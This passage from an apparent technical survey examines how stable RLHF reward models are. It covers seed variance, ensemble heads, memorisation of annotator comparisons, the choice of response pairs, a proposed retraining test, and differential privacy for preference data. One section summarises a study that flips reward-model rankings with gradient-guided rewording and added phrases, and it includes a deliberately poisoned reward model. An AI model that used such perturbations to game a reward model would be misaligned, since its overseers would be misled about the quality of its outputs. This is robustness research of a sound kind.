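In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction on a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. They retrained a reward model on the same 5,997 pairs but changed the labels so that headers, lists, closing summaries or lists of resources gained or lost reward. They then trained copies of six policies for 200 steps with each of eight edited reward models and one unedited control, for 54 runs in total. Before the runs began, they fixed every forecast.

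Two of the edits made responses so long that many hit the length limit, and the team excluded these edits from the main analysis under a rule set in advance. For the other six, the forecast gave the right direction for all 20 changes where its sign was the same for every starting policy. It explained 82% of the change in headers, lists and length. A forecast based on how much deleting a feature lowers the score explained only 50%, mainly because it missed changes in length.

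The policies moved much less than the exponential formula predicts for fully trained ones. In the notation used here, β was 200, but the changes after 200 steps were the size the formula predicts for a β between 41 and 49. In longer runs, raising β from 100 to 400 roughly doubled the eventual change in formatting instead of quadrupling it. A real training run may therefore be less sensitive to a reward change than the formula suggests.

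Wang and colleagues also replaced the original reward model, trained on 3,000 pairs, with three others trained on 20,000 or 80,000 pairs. This is the closest the study comes to adding comparisons, although one replacement also used a different base model. Without refitting, the forecast explained 66% of the resulting changes. The study did not test removing just one response or adding a near-duplicate. For such small edits, developers would first have to average over several retrained reward models, because otherwise Δr would mostly reflect random differences between training runs.

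Predicting whether an edit improves the policy was harder. The team measured how much the trained reward model overrated responses compared with two stronger reward models. Early in training, the forecast ranked the six edits by their effect on this gap with a rank correlation of 0.94. By step 200, the correlation had fallen to −0.77, so the edits that looked best after 30 steps tended to be the worst. The three replacement models kept their predicted order. The reversal seemed to be related to how far each policy had moved from its starting point, and the policies moved furthest after edits that reduced the reward for headers. Wang and colleagues recommend recomputing the covariance during training, because the policy's own responses change which features gain reward.

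## How unstable are current reward models when someone measures them?

Retraining a reward model on the same comparisons with a new random seed changes how it orders many responses. Researchers have also retrained reward models on comparisons from different annotators and on different response pairs, and tested trained models on reworded responses. The results are all called instability, but only some of them are relevant to adding or removing candidates.

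### A new random seed

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, measured how the random seed affects a reward model with 8 billion parameters. The seed sets the starting values of newly added parameters and the order of the training examples. The researchers trained the model five times with different seeds and five times with the same seed. They tested every run on RewardBench 2, which checks whether a reward model scores better responses above worse ones in six categories. Runs with the same seed can still differ slightly, because calculations spread over several processors can round numbers in a different order each time.

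| RewardBench 2 category | Standard deviation, five seeds | Standard deviation, one seed five times |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 0.019 | 0.005 |
| Focus | 0.029 | 0.006 |
| Mathematics | 0.030 | 0.007 |
| Precise instruction following | 0.031 | 0.007 |
| Safety | 0.036 | 0.006 |
| Ties | 0.072 | 0.008 |
| Average of all six | 0.011 | 0.004 |

Benchmark scores run from 0 to 1, so the largest figure, 0.072, is about seven percentage points. It is the spread of one category's benchmark score, not the spread of the rewards or the share of pairs that change order. The Ties category tests how a reward model handles answers of similar quality, where a small change in the scores matters most. The overall average varies much less because gains in one category partly cancel losses in another.

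Five seeds may be too few to show the full spread. In Safety, the five seeds improved on the starting model by an average of 0.453, while the seed that the team repeated improved on it by 0.546, which is 2.6 standard deviations above that average.

Melikidze and colleagues count a difference of 0.02 in the overall average as significant. But if single runs have a standard deviation of 0.011, two runs of the same recipe will differ by at least 0.02 about one time in five. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuned language models, treats the spread between seeds as the result of "doing nothing", and every other effect has to be distinguishable from it. In that project, the variation between training runs was about twice as large as the error bar people usually quote.

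A reward model's benchmark score can stay stable while its rankings change. Two reward models that each order 80% of pairs correctly could agree on every pair or disagree on as many as 40%. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski counted the disagreements and found that retrained small models ordered 15% to 19% of pairs differently.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

Training several full reward models takes a lot of computation, so researchers often train one large network and attach several small scoring layers, or *heads*, to it. They then use the spread of the heads' scores to measure uncertainty.

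Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, measured how much scores varied across ten reward heads on a Gemma model of 2 billion parameters. They first trained the whole model with one head on about 50,000 comparisons, stopping early. They then froze everything below the head, added nine more heads and trained all ten. On four parts of the original RewardBench, the median variance of the ten scores for a preferred response was above 3.8, a standard deviation of about 2 points. The gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses also varied across heads, so the heads did not differ only by an added constant.

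Every head can rank the same response first even when the variance is large. For example, a gap that ranges from 8 to 12 across heads varies a lot, but it is positive for all of them.

The ten heads also share all their features, so their disagreement excludes any variation that would come from retraining the rest of the network. But each head is a linear function with a convex loss, so training all ten to the minimum would normally give them nearly the same scores. Some of the measured disagreement therefore probably comes from different starting values and incomplete training.

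Developers can also control how much the members of an ensemble disagree. Melikidze and colleagues use an ensemble of 20 heads to decide which responses to compare next. One penalty keeps the scores centred near zero, so that the heads do not come to differ by a constant. A second penalty keeps each head close to its own random starting values, because otherwise all the heads might converge on one solution. Strengthening the second penalty would make the heads disagree more on the same data. Such an ensemble can help to find responses with uncertain scores, but its spread does not measure how much the scores would change if the full model were retrained.

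### Different annotators

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, changed the training data itself. They trained 25 reward models with 1 billion parameters on PRISM, a public dataset in which about 1,400 people rated responses from language models. Each person's comparisons were missing from 5 of the 25 training sets. For every comparison, the team then calculated how much training on it raised the predicted probability p of the annotator's choice:

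$$M = \mathbb{E}\big[p \mid \text{comparison in training data}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p \mid \text{comparison left out}\big]$$

If the 20 models that trained on a comparison give the annotator's choice an average probability of 0.9, and the other five give it 0.6, M is 0.3. Verhoeven and colleagues call M *counterfactual memorisation*. It resembles Bousquet and Elisseeff's pointwise stability, which also concerns the loss on the removed comparison. But here a fifth of all annotators leave the data at once, so M does not isolate the effect of removing one comparison.

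For most comparisons, the reward models gave the annotator's choice a high probability even without training on it, and large values of M were rare. They tended to occur where an annotator broke a simple pattern, for example by preferring a short response to a long one or a refusal to a compliant answer. Without those comparisons in the training data, the models followed the pattern. This fits the influence-function result that surprising comparisons have the largest effect.

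The size of M also depends on how long developers train the reward model. Verhoeven and colleagues made three passes through the data to study memorisation, although accuracy on new PRISM comparisons peaked at 65% after one pass and then fell to 63%. M would probably be smaller in a reward model trained for only one pass. Each estimate for a left-out comparison rests on only five runs. A smaller repeat with 3-billion-parameter models led to the same conclusions.

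M does not capture how removing one person's comparisons changes the predictions for everyone else. Someone could measure this by comparing how all 25 models rank the same new response pairs. Training a few more models with the same annotators but different seeds would show how much of the variation comes from the seeds.

### Which model wrote the response

The responses at the start of each PRISM conversation came from 21 language models. Verhoeven and colleagues fitted a regression to predict M from features of each comparison. Which language models wrote the responses contributed most, with an average contribution of 0.45, compared with 0.25 for how strongly the annotator preferred one response and 0.20 for length and complexity. The reward models never saw the language models' names, so they must have relied on traces in the text, such as style.

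This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because the identity of the writing model explained only 2% of the variation in M on its own, while the strength of the annotator's preference explained 21%. Model identity therefore contributed mostly in combination with other features. The regression also can show associations but not causes.

Judging a response by the style of the model that wrote it is often harmless, because some models write better responses than others. The reward models' average scores ranked the 21 models much as the annotators did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.85. The shortcut fails when an annotator prefers a response from a generally unpopular model. Reward models predicted the outcomes of such comparisons much worse when they had not trained on them.

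A reward model that relies on style could also be sensitive to the candidate set. If developers add thousands of responses from a new language model that mostly beats the others, the reward model might raise its scores for anything written in the new model's style, including poor answers. Verhoeven and colleagues did not drop a source model and retrain to test this.

Using a single source model removes this shortcut but may leave others. Verhoeven and colleagues repeated the experiment on the English part of Community Alignment, a dataset of 137,000 comparisons where one Llama model wrote every response. M was high for annotators with at most a secondary education. Almost all of these annotators had joined in a second wave of recruitment, and the team found no clear difference in their English or their topics. The way the dataset was assembled had left a pattern that the reward models could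 pick up.

### Different pairs from the same pool

Melikidze and colleagues come closer to testing the effect of changing the candidates. They collected responses from 30 language models to the prompts in the UltraFeedback dataset. From this pool they built several training sets, each with one pair of responses per prompt, and trained the same base model on each set. The sets were designed to differ only in the rule for choosing the pair, although the team also tuned some selection settings for each rule. Except where noted, a large language model scored each response from 1 to 5, and the higher-scoring response in each pair counted as preferred.

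| Rule for choosing the pair | Average judge score, preferred and rejected | Gain on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest plausible quality gap (DeltaUCB) | 4.71 and 2.11 | +0.339 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 4.93 and 1.61 | +0.318 |
| Random | 4.52 and 3.56 | +0.278 |
| Two responses likely to be among the best | 4.86 and 4.58 | +0.224 |
| One large and one small Qwen model, no judge | 4.55 and 2.92 | +0.100 |

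The largest and smallest gains differ by 0.239, more than 20 times the standard deviation between seeds, so the choice of pairs can matter far more than the seed. Smaller differences in the table are less certain. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the DeltaUCB selection with five seeds, the average gain was 0.282, about the same as for random pairs. Seed noise is unlikely to explain such a large drop from the 0.339 in the table, so the two experiments probably used different settings.

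The Qwen pairs did worst, even though their average quality gap of 1.63 was larger than the 0.96 for random pairs. Their preferred response always came from the larger model, so a reward model could fit every comparison by recognising which of the two models had written the text, which would not help on a benchmark with responses from many sources. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor result to a lack of diversity. Wrong labels may also have contributed, because the larger model's response counted as preferred even when it was worse. The Qwen pairs also did worst on three other collections of prompts, with gains between 0.085 and 0.153.

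The team also removed source models from the pool in an experiment that trained policies directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The average gain on four benchmarks was 0.112 with all 30 models in the pool. It was 0.017 with only the 15 largest, since strong candidates alone provided few clear contrasts to learn from. It was 0.073 with only the 15 smallest, and 0.090 with the five largest and five smallest together.

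These experiments replace most of the training pairs or a large part of the pool. None of them removes single responses from candidate sets, retrains the reward model and counts how many rankings change. The Paris case study did add a near-duplicate topic and retrain, but it covered only one prompt. The evidence from larger reward models is therefore indirect. It shows that the mix of candidates can matter a great deal, but not how much a typical small edit matters.

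### Different wording

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tests finished reward models without retraining them. The researchers took response pairs that a model had ordered correctly and altered the text in ways meant to preserve its substance. One method reworded both responses, and another added short phrases that praised or criticised them. The study covers two Skywork models from the same family as the one in Amazon's recipe, a safety-trained model called Beaver, and a model trained on deliberately poisoned data. The table gives results for the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF.

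| Reward model | Pairs correct at first | Flipped by rewording | Flipped by added phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 61.9% | 41.0% | 36.0% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 4B | 63.8% | 37.8% | 33.1% |
| Beaver 7B | 53.0% | 53.2% | 76.0% |
| Poisoned 7B | 73.9% | 30.7% | 26.6% |

The flip rates count only pairs that the reward model ranked correctly at first. They don't measure how often ordinary rewording would flip the order, because the rewording procedure used the reward model's own gradients to find sensitive words and kept editing until the order flipped or it ran out of attempts. For the added phrases, the researchers tried up to five combinations and counted a flip if any of them reversed the order. A phrase that criticises a response might also change a human reader's judgement, so not every flip in the last column is clearly a mistake.

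Three of the models had even higher flip rates on TruthfulQA questions, between 60% and 99%. But those models had initially ordered only 14% to 28% of the pairs correctly, so these rates apply only to a small and unusual group of pairs.

To repair the flips, the researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. Altered text activated an unusual set of features. One repair turns those features down, and the other uses all the features to calculate a correction to the score.

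For the Llama-based Skywork model, the correction restored the right order in 81.3% of the pairs that added phrases had flipped, and left 96.1% of the unaltered pairs correct. The share restored fell to 68.7% for kinds of phrases that were not in the correction's training data. The correction restored only 20.5% of the pairs that rewording had flipped. A second repair, turning features down, restored 29.5% of the reworded pairs but left only 85.8% of the unaltered ones correct. It also lowered the smaller Skywork model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 83.0% to 59.6%.

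Sensitivity to wording is a different property from stability to training data. A wording test changes the text that a fixed reward model scores, while a stability test changes the training data and scores the same text again. A model can pass either test and fail the other. For example, removing training comparisons cannot change a rule that scores every response by its length, but a shorter paraphrase can easily change which response the rule prefers. A reward model could also give all paraphrases of an answer the same score and still rank the answers differently after each retraining.

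Robustness to approximate clones requires that near-duplicate responses get nearly equal scores, and that adding a near-duplicate and retraining has little effect on the scores of the other responses. A reward model that is very sensitive to wording would fail the first requirement, but a wording test cannot check the second.

### A retraining test for removed responses

A team with a ranked preference dataset could directly measure the effect of removing candidates. The dataset needs at least three ranked responses per prompt, and preferably four or more, because removing one response from a pair leaves nothing to compare.

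1. Set aside test prompts, each with a fixed list of responses that play no part in training.
2. Train several reward models on the full dataset, each with a different seed.
3. Remove one response per training prompt, together with all its comparisons, and train the same number of reward models with new seeds.
4. Align the scores. For each test prompt, subtract the model's average score over the fixed responses, then rescale each model so that its typical score gap is the same.
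5. Count the pairs that two models order differently, and the prompts for which they choose a different best-of-n winner.

Step 4 makes changes in the score gaps comparable but does not affect the counts in step 5, because neither adjustment changes the order. The team should also report the rescaling factors, because a KL-regularised policy responds to the size of the gaps as well as the order.

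The count in step 5 has to cover three kinds of model pair: two models from the full data, two from the reduced data, and one of each. For a given pair of test responses, let p be the probability that a training run on the full data puts the first response ahead, and let q be the same probability for the reduced data. Two runs on the full data disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two on the reduced data with probability 2q(1 − q). One run of each kind disagrees with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the first two from the third gives

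$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) - \big[p(1-p) + q(1-q)\big] = (p-q)^2$$

The excess is zero exactly when the edit does not change how often the first response wins. If the edit lowers that probability from 0.9 to 0.6, for example, mixed pairs of models disagree 42% of the time, while pairs trained on the same data disagree 33% of the time on average, so the excess is 9 percentage points. Comparing mixed pairs only with pairs trained on the full data, which disagree 18% of the time, would wrongly count the extra seed noise between runs on the reduced data as part of the change.

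Detecting a small difference in flip rates takes many test pairs. Telling 6% from 4% requires about 1,900 independent pairs in each arm, for 80% power at the usual 5% significance level. A two-point difference matters because, by the formula above, it corresponds to a typical shift of about 14 percentage points in the probability that one response ranks first. If seeds alone flip 17% of pairs, as in the small models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained, telling 19% from 17% takes about 5,800 pairs in each arm. Pairs from the same prompt are not independent, so each prompt should contribute only one pair to these totals.

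Extra test pairs cannot replace extra training runs. All the pairs that one reward model scores are affected by the same random variation in its training, so 5,800 pairs scored by two models are still evidence about only two runs. With five runs on each dataset, the team can check whether the excess is due to chance by comparing it across all 126 ways to divide the ten models into two groups of five. If the edit has no effect, the true division has a 1 in 126 chance of having the largest excess. With three runs on each dataset, there are only ten divisions, so that chance is 1 in 10, which is too high for a test at the 5% level.

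Removing a response also removes data, so the test needs a control that loses the same number of comparisons. With four responses, there are 20 ways to keep three of the six comparisons. Four of these remove one response completely, and the other 16 keep all four responses. A third group of reward models could be trained on sets drawn from those 16. Any difference between this group and the models from step 3 would then come from losing a response, not from having less data.

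Which response the team removes also matters. If they remove one of four responses at random for each prompt, every comparison has the same 50% chance of staying. The average loss over many prompts therefore keeps the same minimum, so a reward model with shared parameters should show little except finite-sample sensitivity. The team has to remove responses by a rule, such as every response from one source model, to test for composition sensitivity. They could also add a paraphrase of the weakest response to each prompt and collect new judgements for its comparisons. Repeating the test with more data would show whether the excess shrinks or levels off.

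For best-of-n, a changed winner matters only if the new response differs in substance, since two paraphrases may swap places at the top without affecting the user. Comparing the old and new winners for a sample of prompts would show whether they differ in this way. The training is feasible for small models. Verhoeven and colleagues trained 25 reward models on each of two datasets, and the full design here needs 15 runs, five for each of three groups.

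## What does differential privacy guarantee about a removed comparison or response?

In the retraining test, random variation between training runs can hide the effect of removing a response. With differential privacy, developers hide such effects deliberately by adding enough noise during training that nobody can reliably tell from the result whether any one record was in the data. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced the idea in 2006 to protect people whose records are in a dataset, but it is also a form of algorithmic stability.

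### What ε and δ mean

Let M be a randomised training procedure, and call two datasets D and D′ neighbours if they differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours and every set O of possible outputs,

$$P\big(M(D) \in O\big) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P\big(M(D') \in O\big) + \delta$$

The guarantee is *pure* if δ is 0 and *approximate* otherwise.

In differential privacy, ε limits what an observer can learn about one record. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, express this as a limit on betting odds. Under pure differential privacy, seeing the output can change an observer's odds by at most a factor of e^ε. An observer who starts out 50% sure can end up at most 52.5% sure with ε = 0.1, 73% with ε = 1, and 99.3% with ε = 5.

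Roughly, δ is the probability that this limit fails. It should be far below 1/n for a dataset of n records, because a procedure that publishes one randomly chosen record satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n.

### From privacy to stability

Suppose a loss f always lies between 0 and 1. Pure privacy then limits how much its expected value can change:

$$\mathbb{E}\,f(M(D)) = \int_0^1 P\big(f(M(D)) > t\big)\,dt \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\int_0^1 P\big(f(M(D')) > t\big)\,dt = e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\,f(M(D'))$$

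$$\mathbb{E}\,f(M(D)) - \mathbb{E}\,f(M(D')) \;\le\; (e^{\varepsilon}-1)\,\mathbb{E}\,f(M(D')) \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}-1$$

Swapping D and D′ gives the same limit in the other direction. Together, the two limits give uniform stability, averaged over the procedure's randomness. The limit is 0.105 for ε = 0.1, but 1.72 for ε = 1, which is useless for a loss that cannot exceed 1. Applying the definition to each event and its complement gives a tighter limit of (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which is 0.05 for ε = 0.1 and 0.46 for ε = 1.

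This limit also applies to rankings, policies and anything else that developers compute from a private reward model without using the data again. This is called the *post-processing* property. With ε = 1, removing one comparison changes the probability that A outranks B by at most 0.46, even if the two are almost tied. In that case, the earlier bounds on scores could not rule out that the removal would be certain to swap them.

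However, the guarantee applies to the probabilities of outcomes, not to single training runs. For example, a procedure that ignores the data and ranks responses at random has ε = 0, but two runs of it disagree on half of all pairs on average.

### What counts as one record

A guarantee with ε = 1 can be strong or nearly worthless, depending on the record it protects. *Label privacy* protects only the annotator's label for two known responses. Neighbouring datasets contain the same text and differ in one label, so the guarantee covers a changed label but not a removed comparison.

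Comparison-level privacy covers the prompt, both responses and the verdict. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, argue for it because prompts can be sensitive too. Their example is a question about Parkinson's medication from a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area. They define neighbouring datasets as ones that differ by the replacement of one record. This also covers removal, because the record can be replaced with a comparison of a response with itself, which has no effect on the fit.

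Protecting a response means hiding all of its comparisons at once, and protecting an annotator means hiding everything that person contributed. Under *group privacy*, a guarantee of ε per record becomes kε for a group of k records, because datasets that differ in k records are k single-record steps apart and each step multiplies the limit by e^ε. The table assumes pure privacy with ε = 1 per comparison.

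| What someone removes | Comparisons | ε for the group | Largest likelihood ratio | A 50% guess can rise to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One comparison | 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| One of four ranked responses | 3 | 3 | 20 | 95% |
| One of nine ranked responses | 8 | 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |
| An annotator with 250 comparisons | 250 | 250 | over 10¹⁰⁸ | almost 100% |

The guarantee provides almost no protection for a response that appears in eight comparisons. Under approximate privacy, δ also grows, in this case from 0.00001 to about 0.017.

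Developers can avoid this growth by treating the whole ranking for a prompt as one record and limiting its total effect on training. A guarantee of ε = 1 then covers any change to that prompt's responses. InstructGPT's weighting would suit this, since it already gave every prompt the same total weight. But with nine responses per prompt, 10,000 comparisons come from only about 278 prompts, so each record is a much larger share of the data and hiding it requires more noise.

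*Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) treats each prompt as the record in GRPO training on problems with checkable answers, where there is no reward model to protect. Its overview of related work lists a reward model with a user-level guarantee, the level that would protect an annotator.

### Randomised verdicts

The simplest way to protect a verdict is for the annotator to sometimes report the opposite. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan, 2023) analyses this method, called *randomised response*. The annotator reports the true verdict with probability s = e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite otherwise. With ε = 1, s is about 73%, so the annotator is e (about 2.7) times as likely to report the true verdict as the opposite. The developers see only the reported verdicts, an arrangement known as the *local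 model* of privacy.

Fitting the ordinary loss to these reports makes the scores too similar. If A truly beats B 90% of the time, it wins only 68% of the reports with ε = 1, and the fitted gap falls from 2.20 to 0.78. Chowdhury and colleagues correct this by subtracting part of the loss for the opposite verdict. If ℓ(ỹ) is the loss for the reported verdict and ℓ(ȳ) is the loss for its opposite, the corrected loss is

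$$s\,\ell(\tilde y) - (1-s)\,\ell(\bar y)$$

Averaged over the random reports, this loss equals (2s − 1) times the loss for the true verdict, so with enough data the same parameters minimize both. Building the flipping probability into the likelihood is a more obvious correction, but its error bound holds only when ε exceeds a threshold that depends on the size of the features and parameters, because the loss may not be convex at smaller ε.

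The noise makes the fit less precise. In the bound for the corrected loss, the error grows by a factor of (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1). Since error shrinks as 1/√n, compensating for this takes about 4.7 times as many comparisons for ε = 1, 17 times for ε = 0.5 and 401 times for ε = 0.1. Chowdhury and colleagues also prove that every method in the local model has a cost of this kind. With d features, the squared error is at least of order

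$$\frac{d}{n} + \frac{d}{(e^{\varepsilon}-1)^2\,n}$$

where the first term is the error without privacy. Their upper bound matches this up to a constant, though the constant grows exponentially with the size of the features and parameters.

For a response in eight comparisons, the weak group privacy guarantee reflects a real loss of privacy, not just a pessimistic bound. Suppose ε = 1 per verdict, and an observer wants to know whether the response won all eight comparisons or lost all eight. If it won them all, typically six of the eight reports will be wins. That result is e⁴, or about 55, times as likely if the response won every comparison as if it lost every one. To achieve ε = 1 for the whole response, each verdict would need ε = 1/8. Annotators would then report the truth only 53% of the time, and compensating for the noise would take about 257 times as many comparisons.

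Jiang and colleagues use a closely related method, PrivDPO, for *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Let ψ be the probability that the current policy's implied reward assigns to the opposite of the annotator's verdict. The training update for a comparison is proportional to ψ, and reversing the verdict would change ψ to ψ − 1. With ε = 1, PrivDPO replaces ψ by ψ + 0.58 with probability 73% and by ψ − 1.58 with probability 27%, which keeps the average at ψ.

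Algebraically, this is the gradient of the corrected loss above, divided by 2s − 1. But PrivDPO draws new noise each time it uses a comparison, so a second pass through the data doubles ε. If annotators instead randomise their verdicts once, before training, developers can make any number of passes without further loss of privacy.

### Noise in the objective or the parameters

Developers who can see the true verdicts need much less noise, because they can add it once to the whole fit. This is the *central model*, in which annotators trust the developers but not everyone who sees the finished reward model. Chowdhury and colleagues add the noise to the training objective:

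1. Draw a random vector w with independent Gaussian entries.
2. Add w·θ to the total loss, together with a penalty on squared parameters.
3. Release only the parameters θ that minimise this sum.

If every feature vector has length at most 1, changing one verdict shifts the gradient of the total loss by at most 2. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.001, the entries of the noise vector w have a standard deviation of about 8, which is enough to hide that shift. The total loss grows with the number of comparisons n but w does not, so the effect of the noise on the reward shrinks as 1/n.

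Leaving out constants that depend on the features and on δ, the error is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n} + \frac{\sqrt d}{\varepsilon\,n}$$

With 100 times as many comparisons, the error that privacy adds in the second term falls by a factor of 100, compared with a factor of 10 in the local model. The lower bound also has a privacy term of order √d/(εn), but in the best case the two bounds on the error still differ by a factor of about d. In simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons, error was lowest without privacy, higher in the central model and highest in the local model.

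All these bounds assume that one shared Bradley-Terry model produced the verdicts. They describe how privacy affects finite-sample error and do not cover a compromise between differing preferences.

Noise can also be added directly to the fitted parameters, and the earlier stability bound determines how much is needed. For the linear reward with 10,000 comparisons, removing one comparison moves the parameters by at most 0.01. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.048 in each parameter is enough for ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The noise adds an error with a standard deviation of up to 0.10 to any score gap, about five times the largest change that removing one comparison could cause.

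Protecting a response that appears in eight comparisons takes eight times as much noise as protecting a single comparison at the same privacy level. The error in a score gap can then have a standard deviation of 0.78, and an error of that size would change a predicted win rate from 50% to 68%.

### Clipped and noisy gradients

The proofs for these two methods require a convex loss and an exact minimum, so they do not cover a full neural reward model. *Differentially private stochastic gradient descent* (DP-SGD) has neither restriction. Each training step works as follows:

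1. Draw a random batch and compute a separate gradient for every comparison in it.
2. Shorten any gradient longer than a fixed limit C to length C.
3. Add up the gradients, add Gaussian noise in proportion to C, and update the parameters.

After the second step, one comparison can change the sum by at most C, no matter how sharply curved the network's loss is. This gives a large network an explicit worst-case guarantee for one comparison, which the earlier stability bounds could not provide. Each training step weakens the privacy guarantee, so longer training needs more noise per step to reach the same ε.

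Clipping and noise can both harm the fit. Clipping biases the updates if many gradients exceed C, and the noise affects every parameter, so its total length grows with the square root of the number of parameters. Cho and Sun therefore freeze the language model and train only a linear layer on top. If features have length at most R, gradients never exceed 2R, so clipping changes nothing when C is set to 2R.

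They add noise only while training the reward model. They then use it for best-of-n selection among a public model's responses, which is post-processing and costs no further privacy. For a linear reward, they prove that the regularised value of the ideal KL-regularised policy under the private reward falls short of the best possible by at most order

$$\frac{\beta d}{n} + \frac{\beta d}{n^2\varepsilon^2}$$

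ignoring logarithmic factors, where β is the strength of optimisation. The second term is the cost of privacy, and it becomes the smaller one once n exceeds about 1/ε². Cho and Sun also prove a lower bound for all private methods, which matches this one when n is at least of order d/ε. Privacy can dominate the error in that range only if d is below about 1/ε. With thousands of features and ordinary values of ε, the theory therefore predicts that limited data will matter more than privacy.

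### Measured losses in reward and accuracy

*Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Inan and colleagues, 2023) presents the first differentially private version of the full RLHF pipeline. It uses DP-SGD for supervised fine-tuning, the reward model and the policy. Each user could contribute data to only one of these three stages, so privacy losses did not accumulate across stages.

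Three sizes of GPT-2, trained to summarize Reddit posts with ε = 4, had average rewards of 0.68, 0.92 and 1.06, compared with 1.53, 1.76 and 1.49 without privacy. Raising ε to 8 lowered the largest model's reward to 0.93. A higher ε means less noise, which should not reduce the reward, so tuning or chance must also have affected the results. Wu and colleagues set δ to 1/n, which is large enough that publishing a random record would satisfy the definition, though they note that a smaller δ would raise ε only slightly.

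Later experiments lost less accuracy by protecting only the verdicts or by training fewer parameters. The next table gives the share of held-out HH-RLHF pairs that the trained model ordered correctly.

| Method | What is private | ε | Private accuracy | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrivDPO, Qwen2.5 3B (Jiang and colleagues) | Verdict | 1 | 63.6% | 64.8% |
| PrivDPO, Qwen2.5 3B | Verdict | 0.5 | 59.4% | 64.8% |
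| DP-SGD, Qwen2.5 3B (Jiang and colleagues) | Whole comparison | 16 | 55% | 64% |
| Linear layer on Gemma 2B (Cho and Sun) | Whole comparison | 2 | 59.7% | – |
| Linear layer on Gemma 2B | Whole comparison | 0.5 | 58.9% | – |

PrivDPO lost 1.2 percentage points of accuracy at ε = 1. On its own, this difference could be chance, because accuracy varied by about one point between seeds and the main results use a single seed. But a Llama model lost 1.3 points and a Pythia model lost 2.7, which suggests the loss is real. Randomising the verdicts without any correction reduced the Qwen model's accuracy to 60.3%.

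With DP-SGD, accuracy was only five points better than guessing, and privacy was weak, since ε = 16 allows a likelihood ratio of almost nine million even for a single comparison. Training also took six times as long as standard DPO. Cho and Sun achieved higher accuracy with much stronger privacy, probably because their noise affected only one linear layer and not the whole network. They don't report accuracy for the same layer without privacy, so it isn't clear how much the noise reduced accuracy. Their accuracy differs between ε = 0.5 and ε = 2 by about as much as it varies between seeds.

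*Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that private training with ε between 2 and 5 reduces reward only slightly. The results are hard to interpret, because the average reward in the main Llama experiment was higher at ε = 0, where the model can learn nothing from the data, than at ε = 1 (1.60 versus 1.49). At ε = 3, it was slightly higher than without privacy.

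### Privacy and robustness to near-duplicates

Procaccia and colleagues call robustness to approximate clones "reminiscent of core ideas in differential privacy", since privacy also requires that a small change in the data have little effect on an algorithm's output. But neither property implies the other.

A private method can still be sensitive to near-duplicates. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, suppose annotators judge every pair a million times. Noise that gives each comparison a guarantee of ε = 1 would barely affect the scores, so adding a copy of C would still put B ahead of A. The copy adds three million comparisons, so the group guarantee for all of them is ε = 3,000,000.

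Stronger privacy cannot solve this problem, because noise that hides the copy would also hide people's preferences. For the three million new comparisons to have a joint ε of 1, each would need an ε of one three-millionth. All six million comparisons would then have a joint ε of 2, so the entire dataset could give the reward model less than three bits of information, about as much as three yes-or-no answers.

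Weighted maximum likelihood, conversely, is robust to approximate clones but not private. It is deterministic, so the same dataset always produces the same scores. If removing one comparison changes those scores even slightly, the original scores have probability 1 with the full dataset and probability 0 with the reduced one. Differential privacy forbids this for any finite ε and any δ below 1.

Differential privacy limits the effect of any single record, however unusual it is, whereas robustness to approximate clones does not limit how much a response unlike any existing one can change the scores.

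Developers could combine label privacy with weighted maximum likelihood if only the verdicts are sensitive. The weights depend only on the text, so annotators could randomise their verdicts and developers could then apply the weights to a loss corrected for the randomisation. With enough data, the scores would approach those of weighted maximum likelihood without noise. Protecting the text as well would be harder, because removing one response changes the weights of its neighbours, which changes the effect of comparisons still in the data.

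## Does a more stable reward model have to be less accurate?

A reward model that gives every response the same score is perfectly stable, because no edit to the data changes it, but it is useless because it cannot rank any response above another. At the other extreme, a model that follows its training data too closely can be both unstable and inaccurate. Stability and accuracy therefore conflict only over part of the range between these extremes.

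### Stability as a condition for learning

In *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010) show that stability and accuracy need not conflict given enough data. They call a problem *learnable* if some procedure's expected test loss approaches the lowest possible value as data grow, at a rate that holds for every data distribution. For bounded losses, a problem is learnable exactly when some stable procedure brings its training loss close to the minimum. A procedure is stable if replacing one training example hardly changes the loss at any test point, on average over which example is replaced.

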